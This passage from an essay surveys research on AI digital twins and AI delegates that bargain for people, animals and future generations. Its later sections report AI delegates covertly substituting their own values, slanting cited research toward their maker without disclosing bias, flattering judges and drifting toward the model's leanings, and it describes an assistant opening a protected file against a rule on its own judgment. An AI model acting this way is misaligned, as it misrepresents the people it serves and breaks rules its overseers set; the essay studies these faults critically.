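The twins that all answer 3 are more accurate, but they can't be used to tell one person from another. The twins in the second row get every person's answer wrong but still show who minds most. They are also easier to correct, because interviewing a few of the people would show that every answer is 2 too high. No such correction could recover the differences between people that the first set leaves out.

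Peng's twins had some of the same fault as the first set. Their answers varied less than the humans' on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a full twin's answer was closer to that of a model that knew nothing about the person (0.175 of the scale away) than to the person's own answer (0.252 away).

This could badly distort a bargain, because moral trade depends on people wanting different things. Recall Near and Far, the two views bargaining over the local region and distant space. Suppose their delegates rely on twins that move each view halfway towards the average of the two. Near then seems to place 0.285 of all value on distant space instead of 0.05, and Far seems to place 0.755 there instead of 0.99. With a lottery as the disagreement point, the weighted Nash formula now gives Far

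0.9 × (0.1 / 0.755) + 0.1 × (0.1 / 0.285) ≈ 0.15

or 15 per cent of distant space instead of 29. Neither delegate has lied, but Far has lost nearly half of what it should have received.

### Stereotypes, politics and too much knowledge

Peng and colleagues call this lack of variety insufficient individuation, and they identify four other distortions, one of which is stereotyping. The full twins' answers were closer to those of twins built from demographic facts (a distance of 0.132 of the scale) than to any other set of answers, including the real people's. For example, the twins of liberals supported regulating prices more strongly than the liberals themselves did.

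Twins also tended to be more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views, and for people who attended religious services moderately often. If this holds for moral views too, people with unusual views would get the least accurate twins, though they may have the most to gain from a trade.

The ideological distortion matters most for a delegate. The twins were more likely than their human counterparts to believe that people are fair and can be trusted. They were more willing to pay higher taxes to improve everyone's healthcare, more favourable to government regulation of fees, and judged people who donate to both political parties more kindly. They were also friendlier to technology, accepting hiring algorithms more readily and finding targeted online advertising less intrusive. When rating creativity, they marked ideas down for coming from humans.

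Suppose a religious community distrusts AI and would agree to an AI-enforced contract only in return for a large concession. Its members' digital twins might greatly understate how much they object to such a contract. The other parties would then offer a smaller concession, and the community's delegate might accept it.

Using more twins wouldn't remove this kind of error, because errors in the same direction don't cancel out as random errors largely do. On average, the twins' mean answer differed from the humans' mean by 0.35 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread). Peng and colleagues calculate that the twins' answers estimate a group's average view about as accurately as asking ten real people.

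The last distortion is hyper-rationality. Twins answered factual questions almost perfectly, unlike the people they imitated, and were better with numbers. They also tended to behave as published research predicts, even when real people didn't. For example, people are often more likely to accept an option if it is the default. In the new studies, the humans showed this effect when choosing a green energy plan but not when deciding about organ donation. The twins showed it for organ donation but not for the energy plan, and their model's training data probably included a classic experiment on organ donation defaults.

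### Newer models and better data

Peng and colleagues also tried several other models, including GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, in case some of these faults came from using an old one. None did significantly better than GPT-4.1, and neither did a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the Twin-2K-500 data. The highest correlation in any of their tests was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with the randomness in its answers turned down.

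The personal data may limit accuracy more than the model does. Peng's team also trained an ordinary statistical program on real people's answers to each new question. Even with 650 people's answers to learn from, its predictions had a correlation below 0.29 with everyone else's answers. The twins did about as well as the program did with 180 people's answers, even though they had seen nobody's answers to the new questions.

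Kinzinger and Hartmann got much better results from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has followed households since 1984. They built twins of 500 people using three fairly small models that anyone can download: Qwen 3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3. Gemma 4 had the best accuracy, 0.788, and Qwen 3 had the best correlation, 0.590, about three times Peng's figure. In one comparison using Qwen 3, giving the model the full personal data raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points over giving it none, compared with 1.4 points in Peng's study. Qwen 3's answers also varied about as much as the humans' did.

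Kinzinger and Hartmann think the panel's questions reveal more about each individual. But they also chose their 183 test questions at random from the same survey that supplied the twins' data. Most concerned matters such as work, housing, income and migration, and a fact about somebody's job is easier to guess if you already know a dozen others. Only about seven (3.8 per cent) concerned attitudes, values or personality. Kinzinger and Hartmann also didn't test for ideological bias. Their results show that twins can capture individual differences, but provide little evidence of how well twins capture moral views.

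Zhang and Ma (2026) tested six newer or different models, from the DeepSeek, Qwen, Gemma and gpt-oss families, on the Twin-2K-500 participants in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*. Accuracy on 17 tasks ranged from 67.8 to 72.0 per cent, no real improvement on the original 72 per cent. Most correlations with individual people's answers were below 0.30, and on about half the tasks they were no better than chance.

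The newest DeepSeek model, V4-Flash, did behave more like a human in one respect, reproducing 11 of 16 reasoning effects that the human participants had shown. The two older DeepSeek models reproduced 7 each, and the other three models reproduced 5 or 6. One question asked about accepting a vaccine, which roughly 45 per cent of people typically refuse. On five of the models, between 0.2 and 9.4 per cent of the twins refused it.

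Zhang and Ma also found that the relevance of the data given to a twin mattered more than the quantity. Twins predicted people's personality scores nearly as well from a selection of closely related answers as from all the available data, but did much worse with demographic facts alone.

Older models had similar trouble with unusual people. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave GPT-4 and three small open models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had them fill in a personality questionnaire as each person. On openness to experience, GPT-4 was off by an average of 0.50 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 0.68 for random draws from the general population. That improvement may not have come from the posts, since two of the small models were off by only 0.47 without reading any. GPT-4's error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of users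 and 1.1 for the least open quarter. Longer samples of a person's writing didn't reliably help.

Di Cursi and colleagues think newer models may do better, and none of these studies tested the strongest models available in late 2026. But models that improve at other tasks may not get better at predicting what an individual would say. Kinzinger and Hartmann cite work by Marcel Binz and colleagues showing that the later stages of training, which turn a raw language model into a helpful assistant, make its behaviour less like a human's.

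### Predicting what a patient would want

In medicine, digital twins could predict what treatment an incapacitated patient would want, which comes close to representing an absent party. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* explains that most people never write down what treatment they would want if they couldn't speak for themselves, and that written instructions often don't cover the situation that arises. The decision then falls to relatives, who predict patients' wishes correctly only about two thirds of the time.

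In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler, who had also worked on the 2006 review of surrogates' accuracy, proposed a Patient Preference Predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, researchers would survey many people about their circumstances, their values and the treatment they would want in imagined cases. A statistical model would then use the answers of people similar to an incapacitated patient to estimate what she would want.

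Some critics objected that this fails to respect the patient's autonomy. If a 70-year-old Catholic widow goes without a ventilator because most people like her would refuse one, nobody has considered her own reasons. In response, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, proposed a version based on the individual in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024). Doctors would consult a language model fine-tuned on data about the patient, such as her social media posts. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, supporters of the proposal compare the model to a "digital psychological twin".

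*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* rejects the idea and proposes another use of AI. One difficulty is the data. If someone has written at length about ventilators, she has nearly left instructions already, and her family could simply read them. The model has little to work with if she has posted only holiday photographs, and its prediction might rest on generalizations about people of her age and religion. The prediction would then be open to the same objection as the original proposal, but the problem would be harder to notice because the answer would sound personal.

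The personalised predictor is still only a proposal, so nobody knows how it compares with relatives. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures*, a review from 2024, notes that programs for predicting preferences were common in advertising but hadn't yet been used in patients' medical decisions. A fair test would compare the full predictor with one given only demographic facts and one given no information about the patient, as Peng's team did. Otherwise the predictor could seem accurate only because the questions were easy, like the one in the stroke study that nearly every patient answered the same way. Even a fair test would have to rely on what healthy people say about imaginary illnesses, as the research on relatives does.

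### Views that haven't formed yet

Twins may not keep up as people's views change. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, built twins from the answers that members of a Dutch survey panel gave before 2023, then compared them with the same people's later answers. The personal data brought the twins closer to the overall spread of opinion, especially on subjects tied to stable characteristics and values. But the twins still had limited success at predicting individuals, and they didn't reproduce how people's answers to different questions fit together. This is a serious fault for a delegate who relies on twins, because a moral view consists largely of how a person's judgements fit together.

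Zhang and Ma tested twins against surveys that Americans had answered at different points in the Covid-19 pandemic. They told the models the date of the survey and what was happening at the time. The models usually recognised this information, but it barely affected how well they predicted people's answers. For example, DeepSeek V4-Flash's accuracy stayed between 0.765 and 0.770 whatever it was told. If twins make so little use of information about past events, it would be risky to rely on them to predict how people would respond to events nobody has experienced.

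How deliberation would change someone's view is harder still to predict. A Warden's twin would presumably say that all 1,000 planets should be left alone, since that is what she says now. A delegate could tell the twin that 990 of them are barren and ask again, but its new answer might be a generic sensible conclusion rather than the one she would reach. Researchers could test such predictions by building twins of people about to join a citizens' assembly, giving the twins the same evidence and arguments, and comparing their final opinions with the members' own. They would also need to check whether the twins predicted which members would change their minds, because a model could get the average shift right and still be wrong about individuals.

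The way researchers score twins also discourages research on how people change their minds. Relative accuracy divides a twin's score by how often people repeat their own answers two weeks later. If a woman thinks hard during those two weeks and reverses her opinion, the measure counts her new answer as inconsistency, just as it would a careless mistake.

Peng and colleagues suggest that it may be better to treat twins as well-informed advisers than as copies of people. This sounds like the idealised view from the earlier discussion of briefs, since the twin knows more than the person and makes fewer reasoning mistakes. But the person hasn't approved any of the corrections, and they are mixed with the model's bias towards technology and its other biases. The Wardens could accept or reject a survey of barren planets, but they would find it much harder to tell which of their twins' answers came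 from better information and which came from the model's biases.

For many questions in a bargain over the future, people may not have an opinion to predict. Few have considered how many galaxies they would exchange for a ban on servile digital minds, and surveys about jobs, privacy or luxury goods don't cover anything similar. If someone would form a view only after weeks of thought, and that view might depend on which arguments she heard first, there is not yet a correct answer. Her digital twin would still give a number, and it would look no different from a prediction of something that has a correct answer, such as her rent.

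## AI delegates: acting for a person or a view in a negotiation

A digital twin predicts what a person would say, and somebody else decides what to do with the prediction. An AI delegate makes offers, concedes points and votes itself. Suppose a Warden's twin wrongly predicts that she wouldn't mind losing one of her ten living planets. A human delegate could check with her before the talks began. An AI delegate relying on the same prediction might offer the planet straight away, and the other parties would base their next proposals on that offer.

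### The result you would have got yourself

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, suggest judging a delegate by results. Under their definition, an AI system represents you if the expected payoffs of the decision process are the same whether you or the system takes part. A payoff is a score for how much a participant likes the final outcome, and the expected payoff is its average over the different ways the process could go.

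We could instead require the delegate to say whatever you would say, with the same probability, in every situation. This is too strict because much of what people say doesn't affect the outcome. If a Warden would write "hands off the forests" and her delegate writes "please leave the forests alone", she will probably get the same deal. But the requirement is also too weak if the delegate meets it only approximately, because small differences can build up during a conversation. A delegate that matches its client in 95 per cent of exchanges has about a 60 per cent chance of getting through ten exchanges without a mismatch. The mismatch might be an odd greeting or a disastrous concession, and a measure of similar wording could give both the same score.

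A useless delegate can pass the payoff test if the process would have ignored its client anyway. For example, if Near controls all of space and refuses every deal, Far gets nothing whether its delegate argues well or stays silent. Jarrett and colleagues partly deal with this by comparing payoffs across a range of decision processes and using the largest gap. Taken literally, the test also fails a delegate that gets its client a better deal than she could have got herself, because the payoffs differ.

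Jarrett and colleagues tested the idea on data from 2,290 people in the United Kingdom who had discussed political questions in groups of three to five with the help of an AI mediator. Each person wrote an opinion and then critiqued the mediator's draft of a consensus statement, which the mediator then revised. The researchers trained two language models, one about 30 times the size of the other, to write the critique in a person's place. The models' input included the person's opinion on the question, along with their opinions and critiques on other questions. The training data did not include any of the test participants or test questions.

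One participant supported a tax on great wealth but warned that rich people would leave the country if the tax was too severe. The larger trained model repeated the warning. The smaller model's response only agreed with the draft and praised how well it captured the nuances, leaving out the participant's main concern.

When trained models replaced one person's critique or the whole group's, the revised statements had estimated payoffs that were, on average, about as high as with the human critiques. Untrained models lowered the payoffs significantly. But the payoffs came from another model that predicts how much people will agree with a statement, and no participant said whether she accepted what her delegate wrote. The participants had also written the opinions themselves, so the delegates only had to write the critiques.

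Replacing one person at a time was a weak test. When an AI judge compared the final statements, even the worst model seemed a fairly good replacement, apparently because the mediator tends to disregard unusual critiques. A bad delegate for a lone dissenter could therefore pass, since the mediator might have ignored the dissenter too. Jarrett and colleagues want to use such delegates to simulate and improve decision procedures, and say they aren't proposing them as substitutes for human accountability.

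### Deliberating while the user is away

Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, describe a public website, Habermolt, where AI delegates deliberate for people who aren't there. The process has five steps:

1. The delegate interviews its user.
2. It keeps notes in a memory, a text document that it uses in every discussion.
3. At intervals the user chooses, it looks through the open discussions, joins those its memory seems to cover, and writes a short opinion on the user's behalf.
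4. It ranks the statements that delegates have proposed as a group position, and can propose one itself.
5. The user can edit the memory, opinion, ranking or proposed statement at any time, and the website recalculates the result.

The website uses the Schulze method to combine the rankings. This method compares statements two at a time and can pick a winner even when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If someone proposes a new statement, the website places it in the middle of each existing ranking until that delegate next checks in. A user may therefore have a vote on a statement that neither she nor her delegate has read.

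When Low and colleagues wrote their report, the site had hosted 140 deliberations, and its 159 delegates had contributed 2,404 opinions. Users can also ask for an interview about a topic before their delegate speaks on it. Low and colleagues compared opinions written after such interviews with opinions written from memory alone. They measured how similar the opinions in the same deliberation were, on a scale with a maximum of 1.

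| How the delegate produced the opinion | Average similarity | Number of opinions |
|---|---|---|
| From memory | 0.745 | 766 |
| By a delegate the user ran elsewhere | 0.747 | 107 |
| After an interview on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions written from memory began with the words "Technical safety governance is", although nearly all the delegates had substantial notes on their users. Delegates with longer memories tended to write slightly more similar opinions. Low and colleagues think the opinions may reflect the model's own usual view of a topic rather than what the delegate knows about its user. Delegates that users ran elsewhere could use other models, but their opinions were just as alike, so the problem probably isn't specific to one model.

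These figures measure how much the opinions resembled each other, not how well each one matched its user's views. The users may have agreed with each other. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who complete an interview may already have more distinctive views. A better test would ask users to write their own opinions first and then compare the delegates' versions with them.

Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through one of the website's own delegates, only 8 had ever revised one. Each week, an AI judge picks the recent action by the delegate that it considers most likely to misrepresent the user, and the site emails the user about it. Users who revised nothing may have been satisfied, or they may not have opened the email.

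Even a careful user would struggle to fix all her delegate's mistakes. If she corrects its memory, it will do better in future, but its earlier opinions won't change. If it has repeated one mistake in 50 deliberations, she has to find and change 50 opinions. The site also can't distinguish an edit that corrects the delegate's mistake from one that reflects a change in the user's own view.

### Why some delegates get more of what they want

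Two people with equal shares in a decision can have unequal influence if one has a pushier delegate. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested this in 5,947 simulated deliberations. In each, five AI delegates represented five invented people and divided a budget between four priorities, such as different ways of protecting privacy from AI. In an earlier trial, delegates had only to agree on a written set of rules, and always did so at the first opportunity. Anthis and colleagues chose budgets because more money for one priority means less for another, which makes it harder to satisfy everyone.

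They measured influence by how close the final budget was to the one the delegate's client wanted. Suppose the client wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, and the group decides on 30, 30, 20 and 20. Two of the figures differ by 10 points each, so the total difference is 20. The similarity is 100 minus half that total, or 90 points.

Clients got budgets closer to their own when their delegates wrote longer messages, cooperated less, stated the client's preferred percentages or spoke later in each round. Telling a delegate to argue more analytically made no significant difference. Exaggerating the client's percentages worked less well than stating them accurately. Of the five models, delegates running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those on Mistral Large had the least.

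A second experiment of 6,000 deliberations, using only delegates from Google's Gemini family, shows how large these effects can be. The first two figures below assume influence changes at a constant rate across the whole range of instructions.

| Change to one delegate | Gain in similarity |
|---|---|
| Messages of 100 words instead of 5 | about 3.4 points |
| Cooperativeness of 1 out of 10 instead of 10 | about 3.1 points |
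| Stating the client's percentages | about 2.5 points |
| Speaking fifth instead of first | about 1.8 points |
| The most influential Gemini model instead of the least | about 1.3 points |

The effects look small, but so does the benefit of having a delegate at all. On average, a client's preferred budget was only 6.2 points closer to her own group's decision than to the decisions of groups in which she had no delegate. By this measure, the gain from writing long messages is more than half as large as the gain from being represented.

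A client with strong views might reasonably want an assertive delegate, but anyone can ask for long messages and a refusal to compromise, whatever she believes. If everybody did, the advantage would probably shrink and the talks would become longer and worse. Anthis and colleagues suggest speaking budgets to limit how often each delegate can talk. The organisers of a moral parliament could also give every delegate the same model and word limit, and rotate the speaking order. It would be harder to require delegates to be equally cooperative. No Pork's delegate has to refuse any deal in which Kira eats pork, so telling it to be more agreeable would misrepresent the theory.

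### What 746 people thought of their delegates

Anthis and colleagues then asked 746 Americans to try three ways of setting a budget, in random order and on different topics. In one, the participant joined a discussion with four AI agents playing other people. In another, an AI delegate interviewed her and took her place in the discussion. In the third, a single AI interviewed her and wrote the budget using her answers and those of four invented people.

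People preferred a delegate to the single AI, but most preferred to take part themselves. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated taking part 7.6 on average, the delegate 6.9 and the single AI 6.1.

Anthis and colleagues also report that delegates closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction and 82 per cent of the gap in fairness. The gap is the difference between the ratings for the single AI and for taking part. On their main satisfaction questionnaire, taking part scored 0.38 standard deviations above the single AI and the delegate scored 0.26 above it, and 0.26 / 0.38 ≈ 68 per cent. The other measures give different answers:

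| Measure | Delegate above single AI | Taking part above single AI | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction questionnaire | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Direct comparison of all three | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Satisfaction during the process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Fairness of the procedure | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% (from unrounded figures) |

So delegates closed between 40 and 68 per cent of the satisfaction gap. The fairness ratings for delegates and for taking part were close enough that the difference could be chance. These percentages don't measure how accurately the delegates represented anyone.

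Participants generally thought their delegates represented them accurately. Their answers about accuracy explained almost none of the gap in satisfaction, so they seem to have valued something else about being there. One person complained of having no agency, and another wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled." People with less cooperative delegates were more inclined to prefer delegation over taking part. Participants' preferred budgets changed slightly more when they joined the discussion themselves (by 15.4 points) than when a delegate did (13.9), so someone who sends a delegate may miss arguments that would have changed her mind.

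The experiment didn't compare delegates with a discussion among humans, because all the other discussants were AIs. When asked to imagine a human discussion, participants split evenly on whether they would prefer it to a delegate. The delegates were also under strict instructions to be honest and brief, not to invent views for their clients, and not to accept or reject proposals for them. A delegate negotiating over galaxies would probably need more authority.

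### Voting for people who don't turn up

An AI delegate could be limited to voting. Anthis and colleagues mention César Hidalgo's 2019 proposal for an "augmented democracy", in which each citizen would have a digital twin that takes part on her behalf. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reviews a theoretical study in which residents vote repeatedly on how to spend public money, and artificial delegates learn how each resident votes and replace those who are absent. In the study, the delegates made influence more equal, minorities got their way more regularly, and the results resembled those under full turnout. This comes close to meeting Jarrett and colleagues' standard, but only because the delegates could learn from how the residents had voted.

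Results from experiments with real people are more mixed. Han and colleagues describe a game in which a group risks losing money unless its members reach a shared target. Groups succeeded more often when members chose or programmed an artificial agent to play for them. But some members gained much more than others, and most said afterwards that they would rather play the game themselves.

In other experiments that Han and colleagues review, delegating to a machine made dishonesty more likely, and people preferred agents that would cheat without an explicit order. Near's supporters could likewise choose a delegate that tends to overstate how much they value distant space, without ever telling it to.

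### One model that plays every part

One AI system could work out what all the parties would agree to, instead of each party having its own delegate. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) discusses this method, called virtual bargaining. The system identifies everyone a decision affects, estimates what each of them wants and could lose, and simulates a negotiation between them. Suppose an AI assistant needs a protected file belonging to a research collaborator whom nobody can reach. Under a rule against opening other people's files, the assistant would stop. With virtual bargaining, it would consider whether the owner would have agreed to let it open the file, perhaps because the work would also benefit her.

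Levine and colleagues think AI systems should choose between following rules, virtual bargaining and real talks according to what is at stake. In one version, the system picks the method with the highest expected product of gains, as in Nash's formula, minus the cost of using the method. Here are some invented figures for two parties:

| Method | Gains | Product | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
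| Follow a rule | 2 and 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Virtual bargaining | 4 and 4 | 16 | 1 | 15 |
| Real talks | 5 and 5 | 25 | 12 | 13 |

Virtual bargaining does better than real talks if the system understands both parties. But suppose there is an even chance that it misreads one of them, in which case the gains are 4 and 1 and their product is 4 instead of 16. The average product is then (16 + 4) / 2 = 10, the net figure falls to 9, and real talks become the better option. Real talks are impossible, however, with hens or with people who will be born in 2300.

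Subtracting a cost also weakens the protection Nash's formula gives against changes in the scale of a party's scores. Multiplying one party's scores by a thousand increases the products but not the costs, so the system may switch to a higher-cost method even though nothing has changed for that party.

Levine and colleagues tested several models on 240 cases like the one about the file. Half were easy cases, in which following the rule and bargaining gave the same answer. In the other half, breaking a rule would benefit everyone. Models told to use virtual bargaining were nearly always right in both, though they wrote the longest answers. Models told to follow rules did badly on the hard cases. Models allowed to choose their method had good accuracy and wrote less. But Levine and colleagues had written the correct answers themselves, using the ideal bargain as the standard. The experiment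 shows that models can follow the method in short, clear stories, but it provides little evidence about whether they understand real parties.

Having one model play every part avoids some of the unfairness in Anthis and colleagues' simulations, because no party gains from a stronger model, a longer speech or the last word. But a single misunderstanding can then affect every party. If the model treats floor space as hens' only interest, no party will mention perches. Separate delegates could catch the mistake, but only if they don't all share it, and opinions in Habermolt were alike even when the delegates could run on different models. Levine and colleagues also suggest a compromise in which a separate AI debater represents each party and a committee of humans accepts or rejects the result.

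In ten of their deliberations, Low and colleagues had two AI judges compare the statement that Habermolt's delegates had produced with one that a single model had written after reading all the opinions. The judges made each comparison from every delegate's point of view. Counting only clear verdicts, one judge preferred the delegates' statement 62 per cent of the time and the other 93 per cent. But the delegates' statements were rather vague. The judges scored them 2.2 and 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 5 for how ready they were to put into practice, compared with 3.9 and 2.9 for statements from a single model told to be specific.

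The two judges disagreed badly about whether those specific statements represented people. One preferred them to the single model's ordinary statements in 26 per cent of clear verdicts, and the other in 87 per cent. An AI judge's opinion is therefore poor evidence that a delegate's client would accept a deal. If the client is alive, it would be better to ask her.

### Clients who can't correct the record

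Most of the safeguards in these systems depend on a living client who can answer questions and complain. They work much less well, or not at all, for an absent party.

| Safeguard | Living person | Moral theory | Hen | Person born in 2300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers questions on a new topic | Yes | Its texts may answer some | Only by choosing between options she can experience | No |
| Corrects the delegate's record | Yes, though few do | Outsiders can, where the theory is clear | No | Too late |
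| Judges the deal before it takes effect | Yes | Outsiders can, where the theory is clear | No | No |
| Takes the seat herself | Yes | No | No | No |

Jarrett and colleagues' definition also becomes harder to apply. A real hen in the negotiation would say nothing about the contract, so a delegate that got the same result as her presence might say nothing either. Imagining a hen who understands contracts would bring back the problem with substituted judgement. The definition is also hard to apply to someone who might be born in 2300, because the deal may determine whether that person ever exists to receive a payoff.

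Habermolt's delegates had notes from conversations with their users. A delegate for people born in 2300 would have only the organisers' brief. The model might fill gaps in the brief with its usual views, and detecting this may require special tests. Five such delegates could agree simply because they shared a model, and their agreement might look like good evidence about the future.

Somebody else would also choose how the hens' delegate negotiates. The participant who felt that her delegate had been steamrolled could ask for a tougher one next time. If the organisers gave the hens a brief, polite delegate running on a weak model, the hens would lose influence and couldn't object. The organisers could check for this by repeating the talks with the models and speaking order swapped. If the hens got a much better deal whenever a particular model spoke for them, the difference would come from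 the model, since the hens' needs would be the same.

Anthis and colleagues' delegates had to let their clients decide whether to accept a proposal. A human trustee could make that decision for hens, and could stop a delegate from giving away something hens obviously need. On less obvious points, the trustee might know no more than the delegate, because both would have learned about hens from the same studies.

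## Detecting when an AI advocate substitutes its own values

Suppose the hens' AI delegate is instructed to prioritize perches over floor space, but it agrees to a deal with cheaper eggs for everybody, a slightly larger floor and no perches. Perhaps its underlying model gives more weight to cheap food for people than to where hens sleep, and it bargained accordingly.

In a bargain, value leakage would mean a delegate replacing its party's values with its own in what it says, concedes or accepts. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, use the term for cases in which a language model's values influence its answer against the user's wishes. By values they mean general preferences that show in what a model says or does, such as wanting money to go to a good cause. They call the leakage covert if a user who believed the model's statements would think the answer was unbiased.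 *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) describes a related risk, "implicit value transmission", in which people treat a model's answers as neutral information and absorb values from its training.

A bad deal doesn't prove leakage, because other faults could have produced the same deal.

| Fault | What happened to the perches | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | The model didn't know that hens use them | Wrong answers to factual questions about hens |
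| Vague brief | The brief asked only for "good housing" | Careful people read the brief differently |
| Weak bargaining | The other side wore the delegate down | Equally poor results for every party |
| Deliberate distortion | Somebody told the delegate to favour egg producers | Secret instructions, or training meant to have this effect |
| Value leakage | The model understood the brief but gave hens little weight | Worse results for hens than for parties the model favours |

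These faults can occur together. A vague brief leaves gaps that the model's preferences can fill, and a model might bargain weakly only for parties it doesn't favour. In an exploratory experiment, Betley and colleagues found that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. Anthis and colleagues found that some models win more than others for any client, so a fair test should compare one model's results for different clients.

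### Reading the brief

Testers can separate ignorance from leakage of a model's own values by asking the model both what it knows and what it approves of. In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models 1,003 speciesist statements, such as praise for a pigskin jacket. Speciesist statements discriminate against animals because of their species. On average, the models recognised 86 per cent of the statements as speciesist but judged only 34 per cent morally wrong.

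Many people think it is fine to wear leather, so the 34 per cent result shouldn't be read as a test score on which 100 is the right answer. But it suggests that the models notice how people treat animals and still show little concern for them. An AI delegate for pigs would have to learn about pigs and also set aside its model's own opinion.

The models' opinions also followed Western custom. They condemned 49 per cent of the statements about fur and 28 per cent of those about meat. In another test, four models were asked to continue sentences about killing, processing or eating animals. They went along with the sentence about 59 per cent of the time when it concerned pigs, cows or chickens, but refused 95 per cent of the time when it concerned cats, dogs or dolphins. A hen's delegate and a dog's delegate could therefore begin with very different attitudes towards the animals they represent,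 even if their briefs were equally strong.

Jotautaitė and colleagues also asked seven models which of two sinking boats to rescue. The models nearly always chose to save one human over as many as 100 dogs or pigs, a stronger preference than American adults or children had shown. But when a human and a chimpanzee had equal mental abilities, the models had no preference, and five of the seven preferred a chimpanzee with greater abilities to a human with lesser ones. Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that models give weight to intelligence rather than species. If so, an AI delegate representing hens might undervalue them even if it were instructed that only their capacity to suffer mattered.

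Refusals and familiar phrases can hide a model's opinion. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a 26-question test on which a model scores poorly if it refuses to discuss animals. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) uses pairs of answers that share most of their vocabulary, one siding with the animals and the other acknowledging the concern but reaching a different conclusion. Because the words are mostly the same, a model's preference between the two answers is better evidence of its opinion than of its familiarity with the subject.

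The instructions given to an AI advocate also matter. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had four models vote on behalf of 100 invented Americans. In one condition, the models predicted how each person would vote. In the other, they acted as trustees, estimating how a yes or no vote would affect the person over time and choosing the better option for them. Fulay and colleagues also asked each model for its own vote, without describing any voter. The table shows how often each model's votes for the invented people matched its own on contested policies.

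| Model | Predicting the person's vote | Judging the person's long-term interests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

Average support for one of these policies, increasing immigration to the United States, rose from 59 to 92 per cent when the models acted as trustees. The models' own votes favoured it.

On subjects where experts largely agree, such as climate change, the trustees moved closer to the experts. This could be a benefit, but the models' own votes also agreed with the experts, so the experiment can't show whether the trustees were using knowledge or following their own leanings. There were also no real voters who could say which vote served them better.

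In Fulay and colleagues' experiment, the models' own opinions had more influence when the models were asked what would be good for a voter. This is worrying for absent parties because most of them need a trustee to judge what would be good for them.

### Choosing arguments

A delegate can understand its brief and still argue for it poorly. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four models for their opinions on 300 contested questions, most of them moral dilemmas. They kept the 145 on which no model changed its answer when the question was reworded. The models then debated each other, arguing both sides of each question, with another model as judge. All four were more persuasive when they argued for the side they agreed with.

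The organisers of a moral parliament could admire a delegate's speeches without realising that the delegate would have won more votes for a theory it preferred. When a different AI judge compared arguments by the same model, it rated those against the model's own opinion as clearer and more relevant.

Another possible explanation is that the debate judge shared the debaters' opinions. The judge tended to pick the same answer to a question whoever argued for it, with about 85 per cent agreement across repeated debates. If so, the debaters would have won more often on their preferred side even if they had argued equally well for both. A better test would use human judges with known and varied opinions.

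Carro and colleagues also described a judge who disagreed with the models, then let the models choose a side. The models often switched to the judge's side. This is flattery rather than value leakage, but it could do the same damage if the hens' delegate were negotiating with egg producers.

A delegate can also mislead by selecting evidence. In one of Betley and colleagues' tests, a user deciding whether to take a less interesting job asked for research on how much an interesting job matters. Claude models made the research sound more favourable to taking the new job when the offer came from Anthropic, their maker, than when the user would be leaving Anthropic. Most of the models tested never mentioned a bias. A hens' delegate could cite accurate studies of floor space and leave out the ones about perches.

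### Making concessions

Early evidence that delegates drift during talks came from simulated political debates. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) had a model write life stories for 40 Republicans and 40 Democrats and then play them in debates on gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. The agents repeatedly and privately rated how serious the problem was from 0 to 10. A third agent's only instruction was "You are an American", so its ratings showed the model's own leaning.

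Across 40 debates on each topic, the third agent barely changed its ratings, while the Republicans and Democrats moved towards it. On every topic except immigration, the model leaned towards the Democrats, and the Republicans changed their ratings a lot. The partisans drifted the same way in debates without the third agent.

Two further experiments suggest that the agents weren't simply convinced by each other's arguments. Republican agents that debated only other Republican agents also moved towards the model's leaning, whereas a study of people in England found that like-minded groups became more polarised. Taubenfeld and colleagues also retrained a small model on 2,000 answers that it had written in the character of a Republican. The debating agents kept their original instructions and life stories, but their ratings shifted in a Republican direction, which is good evidence that the model's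 leaning caused some of the drift.

Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, tested five other models and had a separate model score the agents' attitudes. Republican agents again moved towards the Democratic agents' positions, which mostly stayed the same. But on some topics, like-minded agents became more extreme, so a model's own leaning isn't the only influence on its agents. Neither study tested models close to the strongest of 2026.

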